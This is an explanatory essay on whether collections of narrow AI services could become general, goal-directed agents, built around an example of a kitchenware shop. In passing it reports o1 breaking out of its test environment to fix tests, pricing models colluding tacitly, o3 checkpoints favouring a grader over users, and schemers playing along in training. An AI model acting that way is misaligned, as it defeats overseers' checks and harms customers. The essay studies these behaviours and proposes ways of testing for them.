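| Someone adds a coordinator because it pays | The owner lets a personal agent read her email, then her stock records, then place orders | A growing list of permissions, and fewer and fewer suggestions that she changes |
| Training produces one | A mail sorter that developers train to raise profits starts to plan ahead | The sorter changes its choices as soon as their later consequences change |
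| Interaction produces one | The services settle into a way of handling late containers that nobody designed | The collection solves new kinds of problem, and no single part accounts for it |

### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky hoped that AI would stay a tool that calculates and leaves the action to people. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this arrangement is unstable because agents are more profitable and more capable.

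The economic half of the argument starts from what people want. A driver doesn't want good directions so much as to arrive without driving. A person who stays in the process also slows it down, and the delay matters more as the machine improves. Let *h* be the share of the time that the person takes at the start, and let *s* be how many times faster the AI makes everything else. The whole job then becomes

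1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed.

Suppose that repricing the shop's catalogue takes ten hours, one of which the owner spends approving the changes. If software does the other nine hours' work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours and her approvals take up 53% of that time. If it does that work a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours and her approvals take up 92%, even though she works at the same speed.

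People can also make the results worse. Branwen describes this happening in "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested several moves and the human picked one. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human errors that the opposing computer could exploit, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings before the game.

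The other half of the argument is that agency makes an AI better at thinking. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop much earlier than one with a fixed number of patients, and a learning system does better if it can choose which data to study. In the shop, a pricing tool can only learn from past sales, while a pricing agent could charge £28 for a pan one week and £32 the next to see how sales change. Branwen adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain.

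This is a strong argument that services will become agents, but it doesn't show that they will become general. The pricing agent has more freedom than the pricing tool but still only sets prices. Drexler's model also allows agents with bounded jobs. A general coordinator pays only if acting across services makes money.

A short essay, *Tools want to become agents*, suggests one way a tool could lead someone across those boundaries. A user asks the tool for the best plan her resources allow. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may put the tool in charge of carrying it out. If the shop's owner asked a planning service how to stop running out of pans, it might well recommend that she connect it to purchasing and let it order the pans. She could forbid such plans, but she would have to think of it first, and the plans she got instead might be worse.

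### Would people keep the strategic decisions?

Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* applies the economic argument to the top of a company. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. Ngo expects the narrow systems to consolidate into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

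In section 27 of his report, Drexler explains why he still expects people to keep making the strategic decisions. Quality matters more than speed in these decisions, so an AI can offer excellent options and leave the choice to a person. A leader in a hurry could scan the options and follow her instinct, or approve in advance a strategy that leaves room for quick responses. The higher the level of the decision, the more she risks and the less she gains by giving it up. Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

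The formula for delays supports him on speed. If the owner spends one day a year deciding what kind of shop she wants to run, *h* is about 0.3%, and removing her would save almost no time. The pressure to remove a person depends on how often the work has to wait for her.

Chess is a harder case for Drexler, because players choosing from a list of excellent moves still did harm. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, whereas the criteria for a strategic decision may be ambiguous, as Drexler points out. The owner might keep a foundry that charges too much because she likes the family that runs it, and no adviser could show that this was a mistake. A chief executive whose shareholders care only about the share price is much closer to the chess player. Those shareholders are also the more powerful people in Drexler's exception. Drexler's argument is therefore most convincing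 for people who own what they run, and Ngo's is most convincing for people who manage something for others who judge success by a simple measure.

A person can also keep the authority to decide but stop using it. Suppose the owner changed 20 of every 100 suggestions in January and only 2 in June. The suggestions may have improved, or she may have stopped reading them. She could find out by having someone slip in ten bad suggestions, blocked from being carried out, and count how many she catches. If she catches nine, she is still in charge, but if she catches only one, the software is making the decisions, even where the instructions require human approval.

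### Personal agents in 2026

The clearest recent evidence on whether people will add a general coordinator comes from consumers' use of personal agents, which are general models that act through their users' own accounts. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Muse can order groceries or call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that about a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it every day.

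OpenAI launched its rival agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month and made them available in Britain for the first time. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. The shop's owner could now get one with the $20 subscription.

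Agents like OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse are good evidence that people will add a general coordinator without planning to. An email account, a calendar and a supermarket's website are separate services, and connecting them to an agent leaves each of them unchanged. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among what these agents can access. Each user's combination depends on what she connected and when, so nobody at OpenAI or Meta designed it. She might connect her email to deal with unwanted newsletters and her bank to buy groceries, which would give one general model access to both.

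It is much weaker evidence that people will give up strategic decisions. OpenAI measures its agents on finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, and Drexler would probably have expected people to hand over errands like these. But a proactive agent has to notice what deserves attention, which only the owner could do when the email from Lyon arrived. With access to her inbox and purchasing records, a Dot might spot the strike before she did. She would still decide what the shop was for, but would no longer work out for herself what mattered to it.

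The companies that sell agents have their own reasons to encourage this. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while most people will use Muse for free (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta would therefore earn money when an agent buys something, but not when it advises its user against buying. This resembles Drexler's adviser, which had a reason to be persuasive because its developers scored it on results.

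Cost works in the opposite direction, at least for now, because agents need a lot of computing. OpenAI held Dots back from cheaper subscriptions until it could run Dots more efficiently, and it now routes tasks to models that use less computing than its best one. Forlini reports that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. If an errand is worth £3 to someone, it justifies running an agent that costs £1 but not one that costs £7, so cost will be less of an obstacle as it falls. The routing also shows how a company can save money without using narrow services, since the cheaper models are general too.

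### Whether training could produce a coordinator

Training can certainly produce a component that chooses between others. The mixture-of-experts networks mentioned earlier contain a selector that learns which sub-networks, or "experts", to use. For each token, it works as follows:

1. The selector gives every expert a score, by multiplying the numbers that represent the token by weights it has learned.
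2. It keeps the experts with the highest scores, often two, and converts their scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. Those experts process the token, and the network adds their results together in proportion to the shares.
4. During training, the network's prediction is compared with the real text. The training method then adjusts the experts and the selector together to reduce the error.

Suppose the selector gives one expert a share of 0.73 and another 0.27, and their results are 8 and 14. The combined result is 0.73 × 8 + 0.27 × 14, or about 9.6. If the right answer was 10, training will slightly increase the share of the expert that produced 14, because a share of one third would have given exactly 10. Over billions of tokens, the selector learns which experts help with which kinds of input. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because an expert that is chosen early also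 gets more training and could otherwise end up handling nearly all the input.

Nobody specifies what each expert is for, so the selector coordinates them in a way nobody wrote down. But it isn't planning, because it scores experts for the current token without predicting how a different choice would affect what happens later. It also has no goal for the document as a whole. The entire network might plan, but the selector would be one small part of that process.

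Training might also produce a component that plans. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory of *mesa-optimisation*, in which training a system to do well creates a search for good actions within the system. The paper lists three conditions that favour this: training that rewards compact solutions, very varied training situations, and tasks that require planning.

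Finding routes between towns shows why compactness and variety matter. A hundred towns have 9,900 possible journeys, counting each direction separately. A system could memorise a route for each, or store one map and a short procedure for searching it. The map and procedure take less space, and they still work when a road closes. By the same reasoning, an internal planner would add little to a translator that does one job, but a lot to a component that developers train to combine services for thousands of different jobs. If a planner appears by accident, we should expect it in the coordination layer.

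The experimental evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. In one experiment described by Pierucci and colleagues, agents learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents skilfully avoided the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended. But they may not have planned anything, because a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour.

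*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. That is more like planning, and nobody had asked for it. But o1 was already a general model, so the example shows what a general component might do in a collection, not how a narrow one would become general. Moonshot's orchestrator learned to divide up work through training, but its developers had built it to be an orchestrator, so it isn't an example of an unplanned coordinator either.

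Psychologists test whether a rat is acting from habit or planning by teaching it to press a lever for food, making the food unappealing, and seeing whether it still presses. An inspector could test the shop's mail sorter in a similar way. She could send it a complaint, tell it that any promise to deliver pans this week will cost the shop £500, and then send the same complaint again. A sorter that works by habit will pass the complaint straight to the reply service both times, and will keep doing so until somebody retrains it. A sorter that consults purchasing first the second time, without a rule requiring it to, is taking consequences into account.

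### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The remaining possibility is that a collection becomes general through interaction. The most detailed account is *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis starts with agents that have complementary skills. For example, if one agent finds company filings, another extracts figures and a third runs code, together they can produce a financial report that none could produce alone.

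The paper gives an economic reason for such agents to multiply. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if powerful models become cheap, a specialised one may be slightly cheaper. But Barnett's argument about training costs implies that small customers will mostly rent a general model for everything. The rapid spread of Dots and Muse also suggests that many people prefer one general agent to several specialised ones. The hypothesis therefore applies best to large businesses and busy platforms, where small savings on each task add up.

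Members of a group can use each other's skills only if they can reach each other. Two shared standards that help are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI systems to outside data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents exchange tasks. Connecting 50 assistants to 200 tools could take 10,000 separate pieces of software, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces that to 250, one for each assistant and each tool. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that such standards may do as much to create general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

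They could do so by reducing *transaction costs*, the time and money it takes to set up an arrangement. The shop's six services have 15 possible pairings. Suppose that twelve of these would each save the owner more than £5 a year, and two of those twelve would save more than £400. If a programmer charges £400 to connect two services, she will pay for two connections. If a standard reduces the price to £5, she will buy twelve. One of these might be the link between customers' emails and stock, which was never worth £400 because strikes are rare. Each service is as capable as before, but the services can now share information through connections that nobody would previously have paid for.

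According to the paper, the pace would depend on these costs. While they stay high, the network remains sparse and general capability comes later, if at all. If they fall nearly to zero, the network could become dense faster than anyone develops safeguards for it. A sudden change is also possible if somebody introduces an orchestrator that is better at assigning tasks and finding the right tools, since all the skills may have been in the network for years with nothing able to combine them. The paper also allows for an automated process introducing the orchestrator, and for a patchwork without one, in which agents find each other in directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

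The patchwork might also include people. In one version, the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire humans for narrow jobs such as physical tasks. The shop owner, who used to decide what mattered and send narrow questions to the software, would instead get narrow tasks from it, such as counting the pans.

Nobody would necessarily notice a patchwork AGI arriving, because there would be no single new system to test. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes several signs to look for:

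- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete become harder.
- New partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents settle into stable groups that exchange a great deal of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

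None of these signs is sufficient alone. The financial team already solves a task that no member can, but it is only about as general as an accountant's office. A dozen payroll services also form a stable group that exchanges a lot of information every month without becoming more intelligent. The breadth of subjects makes the first sign informative, but it also takes the most resources to measure. The paper recommends paying most attention when sudden jumps in problem-solving come together with closer coordination and a build-up of resources. Even drawing the network is difficult, because agents can be copied or deleted and can create new agents. An alarm set at a fixed level may go off late if general capability arrives gradually, so the paper suggests watching the rate of growth as well.

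The patchwork hypothesis is a reasoned forecast without experimental support. A related report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists large groups of agents among four possible paths to superintelligence, but those groups start with AI that is already at human level. The patchwork hypothesis is bolder because it claims that a group could become general even if none of its members are.

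### Experiments on groups of models

Experiments show that groups of language models can coordinate without a coordinator. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired models at random within groups of 24 to 200. Each member of a pair chose a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model could remember only its own recent encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

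The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. They could also develop a shared preference for certain names even when the individual models had none, so testing each model alone would have missed it. A few models that stuck to a different name could sometimes get the whole group to switch to it.

The result is a convention, like driving on the left. It makes cooperation easier, and services might similarly come to agree on what to call a late container. But each model could already choose a name before the experiment began, and the group gained only the ability to choose the same one, which is far short of general capability.

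Prices are a more worrying example. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which language models running businesses divided up a market or competed less, without being told to. Suppose two shops buy the same pan for £20 and sell it for £30, and each sells 50 a week for a profit of £500. If one cuts its price to £28, it might sell 90 in the first week and make £720. The other shop then matches the price, and both make £400 a week from then on. After four weeks, the shop that cut its price has made £1,920, compared with £2,000 if it had left the price alone. If both shops use pricing services that plan more than a month ahead, both services will therefore keep the price high. Each service is doing its job, but customers pay more. The services have coordinated harmfully without a coordinator, and testing either one alone wouldn't reveal it. However, this coordination only covers the price and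 doesn't help either service do anything else.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks more directly when a group is more than the sum of its parts. He uses a measure called *synergy*, which is information that the members provide together and none provides alone. For a simple case, suppose two services each post a 0 or a 1 at random, and the shop raises a price whenever the two differ. Someone who sees only one of the posts can't predict the price at all, while someone who sees both can predict it perfectly. In the notation used earlier for information, with *P* for the price and *A* and *B* for the posts:

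*I*(*P*; *A*) = 0, *I*(*P*; *B*) = 0, *I*(*P*; *A*, *B*) = 1 bit.

Riedl's models played a guessing game in which their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 100 and ten models all guess 12, for a total of 120. If all ten reduce their guess by 4, the total falls to 80 and they have to raise their guesses again. If only five do, the total is exactly 100. The group does better when its members behave differently in ways that fit together.

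Riedl compared three sets of instructions. With basic instructions, the groups showed synergy over time, but the models in them didn't work together well. Giving each model its own personality made the models differ in stable ways. Those differences began to complement each other and serve the group's goal only when he also told the models to think about what the others might do.

The effect is real, but a person had to add the instruction that produced it. Synergy alone is also a poor sign of general capability, since the two services posting random digits have the maximum synergy possible for one bit. Both experiments used general language models, so neither shows that narrow parts can become general by interacting.

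A better experiment would start with narrow services, connect them through a shared protocol and give them problems from many fields they had not been prepared for. Researchers would compare the network with its best member, giving both the same amount of computing. If the network did much better, they would remove its parts one at a time. If removing one part sharply reduced performance, that part had been acting as an orchestrator, perhaps under another name. If performance fell only a little whichever part they removed, the coordination would be spread across the network, as the patchwork hypothesis and the global workspace both allow.

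Until someone gets that result, the most likely way for the shop to acquire a general coordinator is for its owner to subscribe to one. Shared protocols make this more likely even if they never produce a patchwork AGI. The twelve connections that let her six services exchange facts would also let a Dot use all six, and she could set that up in an afternoon.

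## Deciding whether the whole collection is an agent

If the owner of the kitchenware shop connects a Dot to her six services, the collection will contain an agent but won't necessarily be one. A town contains thousands of agents but usually has no goal of its own, while a good football team acts almost like a single agent. A general collection without a goal does the jobs people give it and then waits, but one with a goal may keep working towards it unasked, using all the services' abilities.

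### Rational parts without a rational whole

People who write about AI safety have often assumed that a group of capable, rational AI systems will behave like one large agent. In section 6 of his report, Drexler calls the case for this assumption extraordinarily weak. Rationality here is meant in the exact sense of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet a few reasonable conditions, the agent acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called a *utility*, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. One condition is that the agent never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

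Drexler points out that a system can easily meet these conditions. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the first. A translator that applies a fixed function to each text also meets them, however much it knows about the world. A service can therefore be rational and extremely capable without having any aim beyond its current task.

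Even if every service has a utility function, the collection may not have one. Suppose the container of pans will be late, and the shop could raise the price (A), buy from another foundry (B) or bring the pans through another port by lorry (C). Three services rank the plans and the majority decides.

| Service | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | A | B | C |
| Purchasing | B | C | A |
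| Delivery | C | A | B |

Pricing and delivery rank A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C by the same margin, with votes from pricing and purchasing, and C beats A with votes from purchasing and delivery. Each service is consistent, but no utility function fits the majority's choices, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

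If the shop has chosen A and each change of plan costs £50, it could spend £150 to end up where it started, because a majority will support moving from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A.

A programmer could break the cycle by comparing two plans and then comparing the winner with the third. But if A meets B first, C wins overall. If B meets C first, A wins, and if C meets A first, B wins. Whoever sets the order of comparisons therefore chooses the plan, even though the product's description may mention only a vote.

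Adding up scores has a similar problem. If each service gives three points to its best plan, two to its second and one to its worst, every plan gets six. If the programmer counts the pricing service twice, A gets nine, B eight and C seven. Drexler writes that there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of several agents, so a rule for combining them has to add something the agents don't supply. If a collection shows stable preferences, an inspector should look at its voting order and weights as well as its services.

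Drexler also draws on game theory, which shows that rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Two advertising services working for the same shop, one for pans and one for kettles, might bid against each other for space on a website until the shop pays £50 for a place it could have had for £10. A unitary agent wouldn't bid against itself. The shop's owner can also choose to consult one service or its competitor, an option she would lose if they were a single entity.

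### What Drexler's argument leaves open

The argument shows that a collection of rational services need not be an agent, but such a collection could still be one. Maximising utility is also a poor test of agency, because a system that never acts passes it and people often fail it. Someone who would choose fish over beef, beef over pasta and pasta over fish can still get dinner. Likewise, the shop's software could have circular preferences about pans and still work steadily towards a larger bank balance.

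Drexler warns that collections of services could show unintended agent-like behaviour. He notes a precedent in evolution, which produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems. He expects services to interact badly as a matter of routine, which would give researchers plenty of practice before the stakes became very high. He recommends studying how to design stable and transparent systems, and also studying collections as possible agents to work out how they would behave. He singles out systems built to maximise money as an especially difficult problem.

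### How a group can acquire its own aims

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can become an agent. On their account, an agent has a picture of the world, aims for how the world should be, and the ability to act on that picture to pursue those aims. A company can meet this description, but only if it keeps its judgements consistent enough to act on.

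Majority voting can't guarantee that consistency, even on questions with yes-or-no answers. List and Pettit call the difficulty the *discursive dilemma*. In the shop, three services might vote on two premises and a conclusion that follows from them:

| Service | The shop must never run out of pans | Only a six-month reserve can ensure this | The shop should build a six-month reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
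| Purchasing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery | Yes | No | No |
| Pricing | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No service contradicts itself. The delivery service rejects the reserve because fast couriers could also prevent a shortage, and the pricing service rejects it because an occasional shortage would be acceptable. But the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the purchasing service treats all three results as instructions, it can't follow them all.

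In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of votes, counts all voters equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

One solution is to vote only on the premises and let the software derive the conclusion. The shop will then build the reserve, although two of the three services voted against it. At 60 pans a week, six months' stock is 1,560 pans, which at £20 each would tie up £31,200. An inspector who questioned the services one at a time would find only one that favoured the reserve, and might think the shop was unlikely to build it.

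The shop could instead vote only on the conclusion, and not build the reserve. That works until a later decision depends on the same reasons. If the owner asks next month whether to rent more warehouse space, the answer will depend on whether the shop is trying to avoid every shortage. A collection that makes many connected decisions over time therefore needs either a record of its reasons or someone who remembers them. Once the software has to follow the record, an earlier decision can outweigh what most of the services now support.

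List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude on a particular question can differ from its members' attitudes on it, and that this gives the group a kind of autonomy. The votes and the procedure together still determine the result. But the reserve is an aim of the collection in a practical sense, because it directs what the collection does from month to month and could survive the replacement of the only service that supported it.

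This is compatible with Drexler's argument that a collection can lack consistent aims, since it concerns what happens when something makes the collection consistent. The owner has a reason to make it consistent, because she won't want to pay £150 to end up where she started. But she can do so without giving it lasting aims. A rule that the shop keeps any plan it adopts until the container arrives would stop the cycle and then expire.

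### Processes that continue without anyone intending them

A set of services could also cause harm steadily without forming a group agent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, includes a story in which companies automate their management and production and trade more and more with each other. A company that slows down loses business to the others, so the network keeps expanding until it uses up resources that people need to live, even if no company intends this.

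Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when individual members change, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on which agents carry it out. Suppose ten automated shops each sell 60 pans a week, and one owner switches hers off because she is worried about how much iron the industry uses. If her customers go to the other nine shops, those shops sell about 67 pans each and the total is still 600.

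Drexler's report calls such tendencies *tropisms*, a word that normally describes how plants grow towards light, and distinguishes systems that have them from agents with a will. People might correct an agent by changing its goal, but the ten shops have no shared goal, so people would have to change the conditions under which they compete, perhaps by taxing iron. Critch argues that a collection can be dangerous even if it isn't an agent, so a test for agency isn't a complete test for safety.

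### Four tests for a real collection

Evidence of agency has to come from what a collection does when circumstances change. The measures of group synergy mentioned earlier can show that services depend on each other, but not that they are working towards a goal. An inspector would learn more from four experiments.

An investigator could replace a service and see whether the collection still pursues the same end. If it does, the end doesn't depend on that service. She should also test the coordinator by replacing the model and, separately, clearing its instructions, because the aim may come from either. If another model with the same instructions behaves the same way, the aim probably comes from the instructions. If the original model keeps pursuing the same end after she has cleared its instructions and notes, the aim probably comes from its training.

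She could also block the usual route to a result with an obstacle that the collection can get past only by making things worse for a while. A simpler obstacle wouldn't be enough, since even a river flows around a rock. Water won't flow uphill to reach a lower valley on the other side, but a shop might supply pans at a loss to keep a restaurant that usually spends thousands of pounds a year. A detour like that is much better evidence that something in the collection is choosing actions for their later results.

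A test for unnecessary resources could give the collection a budget of £5,000 for a job that needs only £500. The collection might overspend, ask for wider permissions, rent more computing or keep copies of customer records that the job doesn't require. The job should have a clear end, because almost any resource could be useful to a collection instructed to maximise profit.

Finally, she could give the collection two unrelated tasks a week apart, clearing its notes between them in one trial and keeping the notes in another. She would be checking whether the notes carry unfinished plans from one task to the next. If they do, the short episodes that Drexler relied on for safety would be parts of a longer one. Stored facts, such as how many pans are in the warehouse, would not be evidence of this, since nearly all business software keeps them.

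The shop can be run by its owner, by fixed rules, or by an orchestrator that she has told to maximise profit. The six services are identical in all three versions. These are the results one would expect:

| Test | Owner | Fixed rules | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pricing service with one that quotes in euros | She converts the prices | The shop charges the wrong prices | It converts the prices |
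| Close the shop's account with the foundry | She finds another supplier | The rules try the listed backup, then stop | It finds another supplier, or buys pans from a rival shop |
| Offer £5,000 for a £500 job | She keeps the rest in the bank | The rules spend £500 | It may find a use for all of it |
| Clear the software's notes between tasks | She still remembers her plans | The rules lose some facts but no plans | It loses its unfinished plans |

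The shop is an agent when the owner runs it, but only if we count her as part of the collection. If she goes on holiday for two weeks, the six services will only answer the requests that reach them, and they won't try to bring her back.

If the software follows fixed rules, it is an agent in about the same sense as a thermostat. It keeps the shelves full as long as its programmer planned for whatever happens. If she had listed twenty backup suppliers instead of one, the software would look more persistent but would be no better at finding a supplier she hadn't listed. An inspector should therefore test it with obstacles the programmer is unlikely to have thought of.

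With the orchestrator in charge, the software is an agent by the definition used here. The owner gave it the goal, but the goal isn't quite hers, because "maximise profit" leaves out her fondness for the family that runs the foundry. The goal also has no point at which the job is finished. If she had asked the orchestrator to keep 100 pans in stock until Christmas for no more than £3,000, it would still be an agent, but a much more limited one.

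A collection could fail the blocked-route test because it is incompetent, then pass after somebody upgrades the model. It might also behave well during the trial because the sum is small or the situation looks artificial. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure. The owner would also have to repeat the tests whenever she changed the coordinator.

### Whether varied training creates goals

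The shop's orchestrator has a goal because its owner wrote one down. Training might also give a coordinator goals that nobody wrote down, and a general coordinator needs training on many kinds of task. In section 7 of his report, Drexler says he thinks that learning a wide range of skills needn't produce broad goals. Developers already build systems that explore out of curiosity and plan with imagined versions of the world, but he thinks that applying these methods to even an unlimited series of bounded tasks wouldn't naturally produce anything like a person's life goals. He suggests that people expect such goals to emerge because in animals the same body learns, acts and survives.

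He adds that the phrase "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward) encourages confusion. The training algorithm uses the reward, a number in the developers' software, to adjust the model, but the model can score well without representing that number.

That is true, but training might still favour models that do represent it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

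For example, suppose developers can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they use them all on running one shop, the coordinator can practise habits that suit that shop 10,000 times. If they divide them equally among 100 kinds of business, it can practise the habits that suit each one only 100 times. But a strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out how the task is scored and aiming for that, can still improve over all 10,000 attempts.

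*Physics of RL* examines the same idea with a toy model. Let *p* be the probability that the AI reasons about reward on a given attempt, *S* its average score when it does, and *L* its average score when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected score is

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose a system reasons about reward with probability *p* = 1%, and its average score is *S* = 0.6 when it does and *L* = 0.4 when it doesn't. Its expected score is then 0.402. Training can raise this score by increasing *L*, which means learning the job, or *p*, which means reasoning about reward more often. In simulations, reasoning about reward could take over even if it was very rare at first, if training was varied enough. Each tenfold reduction in its initial probability multiplied the variety required by roughly the same factor. This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average from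 the start and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

Many harmless strategies also work across tasks. Arithmetic and asking what the customer wants are useful in every kind of business. Varied training therefore favors general strategies as a class, and whether reward-seeking beats the others depends on how the developers score the tasks. If a coordinator could score well in all 100 businesses by doing what their owners asked, it would gain little from thinking about the scoring. Reward-seeking has an advantage when the scoring differs from what the owners want.

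Experiments have confirmed that training can spread traits it doesn't directly reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to divide the change in a trait's average between generations into two parts, one from selection and one from differences between parents and offspring. Suppose two of a model's ten attempts at a task show a trait and score 0.9 each, while the other eight score 0.4 each. If attempts reproduced in proportion to their scores, the trait's share would rise from 20% to 36% (1.8 out of a total of 5.0), whether or not the trait had caused the higher scores.

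The paper tests this on a language model trained to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded only according to whether its answers were correct. The equation accurately predicted changes in features of the model's internal activity. A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training indicated whether selection would strengthen or weaken it, but was a less reliable guide to the size of the change. These features aren't goals, so the experiment supports the mechanism without showing that it produces agents.

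Evidence about reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji could not reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

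The two models differ in so many ways that the reason could be the amount of training, its variety or something else. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because neither kept the amount of computing fixed while changing the number of tasks. Developers could test it by training one coordinator on 10 kinds of business and another on 1,000, with the same total number of attempts, and then giving both the test the researchers gave o3.

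If a coordinator became a reward-seeker, the collection would pursue the same end in every task, but perhaps only until each task was over. An AI that cares only about its present score has little reason to save money or plans for later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares AIs that seek whatever training favours with *schemers*, which do so only as a means to some long-term goal. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere, so varied training might favour either. But a schemer also has to check whether playing along still serves its long-term goal. If it always plays along during training, training may gradually remove the check. This is a reason to expect agents with shorter-term goals, though only a theoretical one.

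Developers might be able to keep a broad system's skills without its goals. Drexler suggests training the broad system first, then using it to develop a compact one that can still learn but lacks the information, abilities and goals that would make it dangerous. Extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than teaching it from scratch. Developers should check that the compact system hasn't inherited the habit of looking for the score.

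The shop's owner could test her own orchestrator with a small version of the o3 experiment. She would ask it for an honest count of the pans and let it find a document stating that the supplier's software gives higher ratings to shops with full shelves. If it reports 240 pans when the warehouse has 180, but reports 180 once she changes the document to state that accurate counts earn higher ratings, its answers depend on the rating rather than on her request.

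## Choosing where to place limits

The owner of the kitchenware shop can keep her software from becoming a general agent by limiting what each service can do, what the services pass to one another, or what they do in total. A regulator can choose among the same limits on a larger scale.

| Limit on | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
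| Services | One component that can do nearly anything | Extra training, or the loss of useful abilities | Narrow services combine into something broader | Tests of the whole; tests of the services look normal |
| Connections | Information or plans reaching places that nobody intended | Delays and missed surprises | People add links, or approve messages unread | A lengthening list of links, or very fast approvals |
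| The whole | Particular outcomes, however the parts produce them | Useful actions that exceed the same limit | The limit measures the wrong thing, or leaves out part of the collection | Harm that occurs while the software stays within every limit |

### Limits on single services

Limits on services work best against harm that one component could do alone, such as explaining how to make a weapon. But components that inspectors judge safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose the shop's delivery service keeps a note that a customer is away until the 14th, and the reply service answers anybody who quotes an order number. If someone connects the two, a stranger who finds the order number on a discarded parcel label can learn that the house is empty, even though both services still pass every test they passed before.

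One proposal removes a component's agency but leaves its knowledge broad. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without trying to cause any. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, so its answers stay uncertain when the data fit several theories. Bengio and his colleagues hope that a Scientist AI could speed up scientific research and also check the actions of other AIs.

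The shop's owner could ask such a predictor how likely the strike is. She could also write a short script around it. Suppose the container is three weeks late, so 240 pans that cost £20 each have to last for six weeks. Every morning the script asks what would happen at several prices:

| Price | Predicted sales over six weeks | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|
| £30 | 240 (sold out after four weeks) | £2,400 |
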